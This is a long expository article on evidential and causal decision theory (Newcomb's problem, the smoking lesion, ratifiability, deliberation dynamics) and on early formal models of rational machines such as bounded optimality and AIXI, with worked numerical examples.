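# Applying decision theory to real agents: from formal theory to the design of AI systems

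## Evidential and causal decision theory, and the agent they assume

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most of it rests on one rule, which is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies how good each possible outcome would be by how likely it is, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the highest total. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed this rule for people, but nothing in it is specific to people, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long used it to describe what a well-designed machine would do.

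Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both tell an agent to maximize expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. The difference has no effect on most everyday decisions, but it matters when a choice is evidence of something it doesn't cause. Such situations are fairly rare in human life but easy to construct for a computer program, because someone can copy a program exactly or run it in advance to see what it will do.

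### Acts, states and outcomes

Decision theorists usually write a decision down as a table, a habit that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage and his book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Thoma, in a textbook chapter, uses the example of someone wondering whether to live on a boat:

| | The boat can withstand storms | The boat cannot withstand storms |
|---|---|---|
| Move onto the boat | A home afloat that stays intact | A home afloat that storms damage |
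| Stay ashore | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

The rows are acts, which the agent controls. The columns are states, which are conditions that affect the result but are outside the agent's control. An act and a state together determine an outcome, and the agent ultimately cares about outcomes.

Decision theory adds probabilities and utilities to the table. Probabilities measure how confident the agent is in each state. Utilities measure how much the agent wants each outcome, including the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utility is measured. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has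 utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

In Savage's theory the expected utility of an act *f* is

U(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over all states *s*, and *f*(*s*) is the outcome of the act in that state. Savage did not assume that agents carry these numbers in their heads. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey six axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, on which the agent's preferences match the formula.

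Savage's formula gives each state one probability, whichever act the agent is considering, so it can mislead when the act affects how likely the states are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has used "pass" and "fail" as states although studying changes their probabilities. Savage's remedy is to choose states that do not depend on the act. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, the states would describe how her body reacts to smoke rather than how long she lives.

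In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the need for such redrawing. He treated an act as a proposition, something true or false of the world like "it will rain tomorrow", which is special only because the agent can make it true. Jeffrey's *Decision*, a later chapter on the same theory, gives the formula des A = E(u | A), which means that the desirability of A is the expected utility given that A is true. The theory places the agent and the rest of nature in a single space of possibilities, each of which specifies both what the agent does and how everything else is.

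### The two formulas

Jeffrey's rule is the standard form of EDT. Written out over outcomes O, it values an act A at

EDT value of A = Σ P(O | A) × U(O),

where P(O | A), the probability of O given A, is P(O and A) divided by P(A). A textbook chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, puts numbers on a student like the one above. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% if she does not. Passing without fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

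The trouble that led to CDT is that a conditional probability measures evidence of every kind. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, heads on the next toss becomes more probable, but the first toss has no influence on the second. An act can be evidence in just this way for a fact it does not affect. CDT leaves that evidence out. Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1988), a paper that first appeared in 1981, complained that the noncausal theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His own version uses what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The formula is

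CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × U(K and A).

The probability of K is not conditional on A, so whatever the act cannot influence keeps the same weight for every option, and the effects of the act enter only through the utility term. If K leaves some consequences to chance, the utility of "K and A" is an average over those consequences, with probabilities conditional on both K and A. The philosopher Brian Skyrms published a formula in 1980 that writes out this inner average. In another formulation, the sum uses the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do A, then S would be the case". Robert Stalnaker proposed this in a letter to Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978.

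EDT and CDT agree in the student's case. Suppose she is certain that studying would give her a 90% chance of passing and not studying a 20% chance. Because that hypothesis has probability 1, the CDT values are just the inner averages under it, which are again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, sums up the difference between the theories in two slogans: under CDT an agent should do its best to improve the world it finds itself in, and under EDT it should give itself good news about the world. Improving the world is usually the way to get good news about it, so the two theories usually recommend the same act.

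### Three problems on which they disagree

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories conflict in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) presents a version with a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

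| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. In the remarks that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), he asked readers only to have "enormous confidence" in it. Say that it is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is simply money. The EDT values are

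- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An agent that follows EDT takes one box, even if the predictor is not very accurate. Many readers who wrote to Gardner's column calculated that taking one box has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot influence what is in the box. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both.

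The result depends on which columns are used. Someone could instead label them "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", and average the payoffs using probabilities of 99% and 1%. This again gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal decision theorist objects that the agent can influence whether the prediction is correct. If the million is already in the box, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it wrong. Lewis's formula avoids this problem by allowing only dependency hypotheses as columns, but someone must then sort the facts into those the act can influence and those it cannot before calculating anything.

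People have disagreed about the right answer from the start. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Nozick leaned towards both. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw, and an agent that knows this can follow her advice without hearing it.

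The prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of the same sort when the two players are alike. Two prisoners in separate cells can each confess or stay silent. In the chapter by Schwarz, a prisoner who confesses gets 5 years if the partner also confesses and goes free if the partner stays silent. A prisoner who stays silent gets 8 years if the partner confesses and 1 year if both stay silent. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, so under CDT each should confess. If one prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, the EDT value of confessing is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 and that of silence is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, so under EDT she should stay silent. In the extreme case, both players are the same deterministic program with the same input. Their choices cannot differ, so the 80% becomes 100% and the EDT values are −5 for confessing and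 −1 for silence. Under CDT each should still confess, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

The smoking lesion is the standard example used against EDT. It goes back to a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously in the 1950s, that smoking does not cause cancer but a gene causes both cancer and the inclination to smoke. (Later versions often replace the gene with a lesion.) Suppose an agent believes this, enjoys smoking a little, and dreads cancer. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9, and abstaining with cancer −10. The agent's probability of cancer is 80% given that it smokes and 20% given that it does not. The EDT value of smoking is then 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and the value of abstaining is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. The agent should therefore abstain according to EDT, even though it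 is sure that abstaining will not protect it. It should smoke according to CDT, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not it gets cancer. In the 1980s, philosophers took up the separate question of whether an agent that really follows EDT could ever have those probabilities.

### What both theories take as given

All of these calculations start from a decision problem that somebody has already written down. Both theories need the following:

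1. A set of options. The formulas rank options and do not generate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a common further condition, that the agent must be able to adopt each option at will and at once. A long sequence of future choices does not meet it.
2. Probabilities for outcomes given each option. For EDT these are conditional probabilities, and the usual definition gives no value for an act that the agent is certain not to perform. For CDT they come from the agent's confidence in various hypotheses about what causes what.
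3. A utility function. Neither formula contains any instruction about what to want. Desires enter as data, and the theory asks only that they hang together.
4. A line between agent and world. Savage's tables have it built in, with acts in the rows and everything beyond the agent's control in the columns. Jeffrey's single space has no such division between rows and columns, but someone still has to mark certain propositions as the ones the agent has the power to make true.
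5. Enough computing power to find the answer. The formulas define the best option and say nothing about the work of finding it.

The computing requirement is easy to overlook because the calculations in textbook cases take two lines, but it applies to more than those calculations. Joyce (2005), in *Decision Theory*, lists as a core principle of expected utility theory that logically equivalent descriptions of a prospect should not change an agent's preferences. In his example, receiving $300 and then choosing between a sure $100 more and a fair coin toss for $200 or nothing is the same decision as receiving $500 and then choosing between a sure loss of $100 and a fair coin toss for a loss of $200 or nothing. Most people choose the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other. An agent could spot this equivalence with a little arithmetic, but the principle covers all equivalences,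 including any that would take years of computation to discover.

Newcomb's problem specifies everything that evidential and causal decision theory need: two options, a predictor with a stated accuracy, an agent that wants only money, boxes that are clearly outside the agent, and simple arithmetic. For a real agent, someone has to supply these details. Before either formula can be applied to an AI system that was trained on large amounts of data and now runs on a company's servers, someone must specify what its options are, what it believes and wants, where it ends and its surroundings begin, and how much it can work out before it has to act.

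### What "applying" a decision theory can mean

Even with all five inputs in hand, people mean different things by applying a theory to an agent.

Applying decision theory to an agent can mean judging its choices. The judge takes the agent's beliefs, desires and options, works out which option the theory ranks highest, and checks whether the agent chose it. Used this way, the theory is a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes a decision rational, whatever process produced it. Joyce understands expected utility this way. On his account, a rational agent acts as if it maximised expected utility, but it need not do any maximising or even have the concept.

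Applying a decision theory can also mean building an agent. A designer who wants a machine whose behaviour accords with the theory has to choose a decision procedure, the process or algorithm the machine uses to make decisions. The machine might calculate expected utilities, or it might follow simple rules that the designer picked because they tend to produce the right choices. Even by the standards of a single theory, a good design can lead to a bad choice. A defender of CDT can grant that an agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will respond to that disposition, and still hold that taking one box is irrational once the prediction has been made. Since 2017, philosophers and AI researchers have argued at length over how far disputes between decision theories are really about criteria or about procedures.

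Applying a theory can also mean using it to describe an agent or predict what it will do, without necessarily approving of its choices. An economist does this when modelling shoppers as maximisers of expected utility, as does a researcher who asks whether an AI system's answers fit EDT better than CDT. Results like Savage's make such descriptions possible by letting an observer infer probabilities and utilities from a pattern of preferences. However, the probabilities may not match what the agent believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a muddled person whose preferences among bets on a coin are as if he gave heads a 60% chance, although the tosses he has seen have led him to believe that the chance is 40%.

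## What a deliberating agent knows about itself, from the 1980s

The smoking lesion counts against EDT only if the agent's probability of cancer is 80% given that it smokes and 20% given that it does not. Those figures could come from a survey of smokers and non-smokers, but an agent deciding whether to smoke usually knows things about itself that the survey leaves out, such as whether it wants a cigarette. In the early 1980s the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that an agent with this self-knowledge can follow EDT and still smoke.

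### The tickle defence

Suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, and that a survey of 800 people found the following:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 350 people, 315 with cancer | 50 people, 45 with cancer |
| Do not feel the urge | 50 people, 5 with cancer | 350 people, 35 with cancer |
| Everyone | 400 people, 320 with cancer | 400 people, 80 with cancer |

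An agent that conditions only on its act uses the bottom row, which gives 80% and 20%. As before, the expected utility is −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so the agent should abstain.

An agent that has noticed the urge belongs in the top row, where 90% of people get cancer whether or not they smoke. With the same utilities, the EDT values are

- smoking: 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8
- abstaining: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0 = −9.

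Now it should smoke. Noticing the urge raised its estimate of its cancer risk, and abstaining would not lower that estimate. An agent without the urge has a 10% chance of cancer whether or not it smokes. If it would still enjoy smoking a little, smoking has an expected utility of 0 and abstaining has an expected utility of −1.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where a "tickle" is any feeling that lets the agent detect the common cause. The defence works because P(cancer | urge and smoking) equals P(cancer | urge and abstaining). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the urge "screens off" the act from the cancer.

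Many common causes produce no particular feeling, so Eells proposed a more general tickle, the metatickle, which is a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) traces the argument. Eells assumed that a common cause can affect a rational agent's choice only by affecting its beliefs and desires. If the agent accepts this and knows its own beliefs and desires, it already has all the evidence about the common cause that its choice could provide. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent gives the million the same probability whichever option it considers, so under EDT, as under CDT, it should take both boxes for the extra $1,000.

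Lewis accepted this for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also guide an agent that can't quite tell how strong its desires are, or whose choices partly come from something besides its beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich, another critic, pointed out that an agent can know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they will produce a choice, so it can still learn something from the choice.

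The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a lesion that the tickle defence does not cover. Everyone in his story wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking does not cause cancer. The lesion inclines people towards a decision rule, perhaps CDT, that favours smoking. Since people with and without the lesion feel the same urge, an agent gets evidence about its own lesion only by seeing what it decides. Under EDT it should apparently abstain after all. Eells had ruled out such cases, arguing that a lesion would not affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal replies that people have thought carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades and still disagree about the rule, so many of them must be making a mistake. His version also seems more relevant to software, since two programs can have the same data and goals and differ only in their decision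 rule.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey tried another repair in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He asked the agent to imagine that it has made up its mind but not yet acted, and to check whether it would still want to go ahead. A choice is ratifiable if, judged by its causal effects, it still looks best once the agent takes into account having made it.

Take the predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent that has settled on one box should be 99% confident that the million is there. Going ahead is worth $990,000, but switching to both boxes at the last moment would be worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that has settled on both boxes should give the million a 1% chance. Going ahead is worth $11,000 and switching to one box only $10,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey's advice was to make ratifiable choices. (Researchers have since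 asked whether training leads AI agents to ratifiable policies.)

Jeffrey wanted to reach this result without adding causes to his formula. He assumed that an agent can decide on one act and perform another, and that the decision already provides all the evidence about the prediction. The second assumption fails if the predictor can also foresee a last-second change of mind. Switching to both boxes would then be strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, and Jeffrey's non-causal version of the test would no longer rule out one-boxing.

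### What the agent is choosing between

Ratifiability requires a distinction between a decision and the act that carries it out, which raises the question of whether decision theory is supposed to rank decisions or acts. *Options for Decision Theory* (Mullen, 2018) separates outer acts such as pulling a lever, decisions to perform them, and attempts to carry out those decisions. In one example, Benny does not know that someone has strapped down his right arm. When told to raise it, he decides to do so and his muscles contract, but the arm doesn't move. He has decided and attempted to raise his arm without performing the outer act.

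Whether an option is defined as an act or as a decision to act can change which option is best. Suppose a walker can jump a stream or use a bridge. Getting across by jumping is worth 10, falling in is worth −5, and using the bridge is worth 4. If the option is "jump across the stream", its description includes success, so it is worth 10 and beats the bridge. But if the option is "decide to jump" and the walker thinks she has an even chance of making it, its value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5, and she should use the bridge.

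Mullen argues that an agent's options are typically decisions it is certain it can make. He wants options that the agent can take and believes it can take, and outer acts often fail one of these conditions. When an agent is unsure whether it can make a given decision, Mullen treats its options as conditional statements about what would happen if it decided.

A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every observation. Many policies fail the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's condition that an agent must be able to adopt an option immediately. For example, someone who resolves to refuse dessert all year still has to refuse it each evening. A programmer, however, can fix a program's whole policy before it runs. In Newcomb's problem, a programmer who follows CDT and wants the program to earn money will give it a one-boxing policy if the predictor has not yet examined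 it.

### Deliberation that changes the calculation

Jeffrey's test applies only to the end of deliberation. From 1982 onwards, Brian Skyrms modelled the whole process. The agent begins with a probability that it will perform each act. It works out which act currently looks better and becomes more confident that it will perform that one. This may change its beliefs about the world, which may change how good the acts look, so it calculates again. Deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing.

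CDT gives an immediate answer in Newcomb's problem, whatever the agent believes about the million, but not in another predictor problem that Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death has forecast where he will be tomorrow and will wait for him there. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. Suppose that Death's forecasts are 90% accurate, that surviving is worth 100 and dying 0, and that making the journey subtracts 8. If *x* is the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo, then his probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), and the CDT values are 82 − 80*x* for going and 10 + 80*x* for staying.

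| Man's probability that he will go | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 10 |
| 18% | 67.6 | 24.4 |
| 45% | 46 | 46 |
| 100% | 2 | 90 |

If he is sure that he will stay, he should go, and if he is sure that he will go, he should stay, so neither choice is ratifiable. Suppose he raises his probability of going by a quarter of a percentage point for every point by which going looks better. If that probability starts at 0%, it rises to 18%, then to about 29%, 35% and 39%, and approaches 45%, where the two options are equally good.

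His beliefs settle at that point, but he still has to act, and CDT allows either act there. Joyce thinks that a fully rational choice has to wait until the agent has used all the information deliberation can give it. Brad Armendt allows an agent to stop sooner if continuing isn't worthwhile. If limited time makes the man stop early, what he does can depend on what he happened to expect at the start. After one step from 0%, going still looks far better to him, whereas if he had started from 100%, staying would at first have looked far better.

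Skyrms also used his model to test the metatickle argument. In Newcomb's problem, the EDT value of one box minus that of both boxes is

$1,000,000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)] − $1,000.

One-boxing therefore looks better as long as the gap between the two conditional probabilities exceeds 0.001. Eells and Jeffrey expected the gap to close by the end of deliberation. Skyrms assumed that it shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, and found that an agent following EDT may then never reach two-boxing. An undecided agent sees a large gap and moves towards one-boxing. As it becomes nearly certain that it will take one box, the gap drops below 0.001 and two-boxing starts to look better, so the agent moves back. It settles just short of certainty, with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts".

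The resting point can be extremely close to one-boxing. If the gap is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the agent's current probability of taking both boxes, and equals 0.98 when *x* is 1/2, the agent settles at about a 1-in-3,900 chance of taking both. Certainty of two-boxing is also stable, but the agent reaches it only if *x* starts within about 1/3,900 of 1.

Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's agent stops too early. When it stops, its two options look equally good, but its choice is still evidence about what is in the box, so it has more to learn by examining its own motives. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities keep moving towards each other regardless of how sure the agent is about its act. The agent may lean towards one box for a while, but it eventually takes both. He does not claim that this always happens, and it can fail if the agent believes that the predictor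 knows more than the agent does about how the agent makes decisions. People might rarely have grounds for that belief, but a program might well have them if its developers can run copies of it.

### Probabilities for one's own acts

Skyrms's model requires an agent to have probabilities for acts it is still choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn objected to such probabilities in 1977, and Isaac Levi argued for many years that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no degree of belief about what it will do while it is deciding. This view threatens EDT directly, since EDT's conditional probabilities are usually defined using the probability of the act. It also threatens the metatickle argument, which relies on an agent's beliefs about its coming choice.

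One source of doubt is that a common way of measuring a person's probabilities fails for her own acts. The method is to ask at what odds she would take either side of a bet on an event. But offering a bet on her own act can change how likely she is to do it. Someone who thinks she has a 10% chance of going for a run this evening will very probably go if a friend bets her $100 that she won't.

Joyce answers that this is a problem with using bets to measure the probabilities, not a reason to reject the probabilities themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is in. Joyce adds that a deliberating agent who regards itself as free need not base its beliefs about its own acts only on its past record, because its decision is new evidence about what it will do. Alan Hájek's 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes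 Prediction* also defends these probabilities. The defenders seem right that people can have such beliefs. Someone can wonder whether to have another drink while knowing that she probably will. Levi's point is stronger for acts that the agent is certain it won't perform, since EDT in its usual form gives them no value to compare with the others.

This dispute matters less for CDT, because its formula uses no probabilities for acts. The man in Damascus still needs such probabilities, since where he expects to find Death depends on what he expects to do.

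### Can EDT agents face the smoking lesion?

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski has objected that the smoking lesion problem is inconsistent if everyone in it follows EDT. The problem stipulates that people with the lesion smoke more often. But if everyone follows EDT with the same beliefs and desires, they all make the same choice (unless smoking and abstaining are exactly tied), so people with the lesion smoke no more often than people without it. Demski later proposed a general rule for stating decision problems that would exclude such cases.

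If the lesion makes people want cigarettes more, they can notice the urge and the tickle defence applies. If it interferes with how they decide, the agents don't all reliably follow EDT.

A forum post, *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, defends the example by separating the agents in the story from the theorist who evaluates them. An outside observer can use EDT to rank the choices of people who follow various rules or none, so the observer's table can include both smokers and abstainers without inconsistency. This defense preserves the calculation, but as an evaluation of other people's choices. An EDT agent inside the story can use the observer's figures only if it has reason to think that what is true of a mixed population is true of an agent like itself.

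Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. Neal notes that if all the participants were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike, and predicting their choices would take no skill.

### Newcomb's problem with a predictor that someone could build

Neal's analysis, dated August 2026, describes how someone could run Newcomb's problem in practice. His predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as where they were born and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It estimates how often people in each category take one box from earlier trials, in which other participants were tricked into thinking that its predictions were already reliable. He argues that the answer to the problem depends on how the predictor works, and that whether EDT and CDT disagree depends on what the participant knows.

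In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger one. Its forecasts are then correct for about 77% of the people who take one box and about 77% of those who take two.

A participant who doesn't know her category can apply the 77% to herself. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth about $770,000 and taking both about $231,000. If she learns that she is in the larger category and how the predictor treats that category, her probability of getting the million is 13.9% whether she takes one box or both. One box is then worth $139,000 and both $140,000, so under EDT she should take both. The predictor and the boxes are the same in the two cases, so the recommendation changes only because she knows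 more about herself.

She might instead know her category but have little idea how people in it choose. Neal considers such cases with a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall. If there are two categories of equal size and she has no reason to expect them to behave differently, she should still be 70% confident that the prediction about her is right. If she knows that her category contains only 20% of people, her confidence should drop to about 63%. Under some starting beliefs, someone in the smaller category who takes both boxes should be only 29% confident that the prediction is right.

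Neal thinks that she should take both boxes whenever the predictor works from categories, even if she can't tell which category she is in. To support this, he describes a version in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody, based on what the majority does. Either every participant finds the million or none does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. EDT can still favour one box here, because someone who sees herself as typical may treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does.

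A committed one-boxer need not accept Neal's argument. Neal argues, as John Pollock had earlier, that the participant would take both boxes if she learned exactly what links her choice to the prediction, whatever the link turned out to be, so she should take both without learning it. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, had already replied to Pollock that the two situations are different decision problems. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box before she learns about the link, but not afterwards. Anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter is already assuming that EDT is wrong.

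Neal's answer changes for a predictor that is almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated participant would be conscious too, and someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either and cares only about what the real participant takes home. Taking one box then has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 and an expected loss of 0.5 × $1,000, so under CDT she should take one box. Neal thinks present technology cannot simulate a human in this way, although a developer can already run a second copy of a program on the same input. He also finds that the participant may do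 best by choosing at random if the predictor relies on several imperfect simulations.

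## First designs for rational machines, from the 1990s

The agents in Skyrms's models can recalculate as often as they like, because their situation doesn't change while they deliberate. A machine playing chess against a clock can't, because it loses if its time runs out before it moves. From the 1990s onwards, AI researchers tried to define an ideal machine. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did so for machines with limited computing power, and Marcus Hutter for one with unlimited computing power.

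### The best program for a given machine

A perfectly rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility at every moment. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an act takes time. A program can work out which act was best when it started thinking, but a chess program that did this might take 10^50 times too long. A program could first calculate how long to think, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

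Their alternative is bounded optimality, which asks for the best program rather than the best act. Let M be a machine, and let **E** be a set of environments with a probability for each. V(*l*, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program *l* in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, **E**), among all programs that M can run.

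V depends on what actually happens, so it includes any loss caused by delay. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess, though nobody knows which. That program need not calculate expected utilities or contain a utility function.

As an illustration, Russell and Subramanian describe a mail sorter that has to send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In their numerical example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action, and a deadline falls at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The table also includes an exact calculation that always finds the best action but takes 9 seconds. A procedure that hasn't finished by the deadline scores zero.

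| Procedure | Running time | Value if it finishes | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough rule | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| Better rule | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow rule | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Exact calculation | 9 seconds | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |

The 5-second rule is worth two and a half times as much as the exact calculation. Running several procedures in a row doesn't help, since no sequence is worth more than 0.25. If the deadline were certain to fall at 10 seconds, the machine should run the exact calculation.

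Bounded optimality is a criterion for judging programs, but it does not provide a way to find the best one. The designer has to search for it, and the definition does not account for the effort this takes. Applying the criterion also requires a probability for each environment the machine might face.

In Russell and Subramanian's model, the environment's next state depends only on its current state and the machine's action. Nothing in the environment can respond to the program before the machine acts, so Newcomb's predictor does not fit the definition.

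### AIXI

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward *r*. It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. At step *t* it chooses the action *a*ₜ that maximises

Σ(*e*ₜ) max(*a*ₜ₊₁) Σ(*e*ₜ₊₁) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*e*ₘ) [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] × W,

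where W = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over all programs *p* that turn the actions *a*₁…*a*ₘ into the percepts *e*₁…*e*ₘ.

- *m* is the last step that the agent cares about, and [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ] is the total reward from now until then.
- Each Σ(*e*) adds up over the percepts that might come next, because the agent doesn't control them.
- Each max(*a*) picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent will have seen by then.
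- W is the weight of a complete sequence of percepts. A program contributes only if it reproduces everything the agent has already seen, so experience eliminates programs.
- 2^(−length of *p*) makes each extra bit halve a program's weight, so simpler environments start out more probable.

Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's experience, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Button A gives a reward of 1 under either program. Button B gives nothing under the shorter program and 6 under the longer one. With one step left, A has an expected reward of 1 and B has 6/9, so AIXI presses A. With two steps left, it should try B first. If B gives 6, AIXI presses it again and gets 12 in total. If B gives nothing, AIXI presses A and gets 1. This plan has an expected total reward of (1/9) × 12 + (8/9) × 1 ≈ 2.22,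 compared with 2 for pressing A twice. The formula balances exploring against collecting known rewards without a separate rule for exploration.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal on average. Other agents can do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by AIXI's own starting probabilities. These probabilities depend partly on the choice of programming language. A program that is 20 bits longer in another language has about a millionth of the weight there.

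No computer can run AIXI. There are infinitely many programs to add up, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. A computer could approximate W by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but there would be no way to tell how much weight was still missing, and even a little more could change which action looks best. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that exact AIXI is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses guaranteed to settle eventually on AIXI's choice. Such a program does exist for a version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best.

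### An agent outside its world

The programs in AIXI's formula take actions as inputs and return percepts, but none of them describes the process that selects the actions. The model is dualistic, meaning that agent and environment are separate and interact only through fixed inputs and outputs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her.

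EDT and CDT recommend the same actions in such a model. The environment has no information about the agent except its past actions, so a new action can't be evidence of anything it doesn't cause.

Dualism causes trouble when events in the world can change the agent's own calculations. Suppose that a fault in AIXI's computer will make it press the wrong button tomorrow and lose a reward of 10, and that it could repair the fault today by giving up a reward of 1. AIXI's formula assumes that it will choose the best action tomorrow whether or not it makes the repair, so it has no reason to make it. AIXI might learn to avoid some dangers, because it can represent an environment in which rewards stop for ever after a certain action, but it can't represent damage that makes it choose badly.

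AIXI also has trouble with a second AIXI, because an environment that contains one is not among its hypotheses. A computer can approximate from below, in the way described for W, every environment AIXI considers, but it can't approximate AIXI's behaviour this way. The standard theorem guaranteeing that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate requires the agent to give some probability to the true hypothesis, so it doesn't apply here. Two AIXIs playing a game might still learn to predict each other, but nothing guarantees it.

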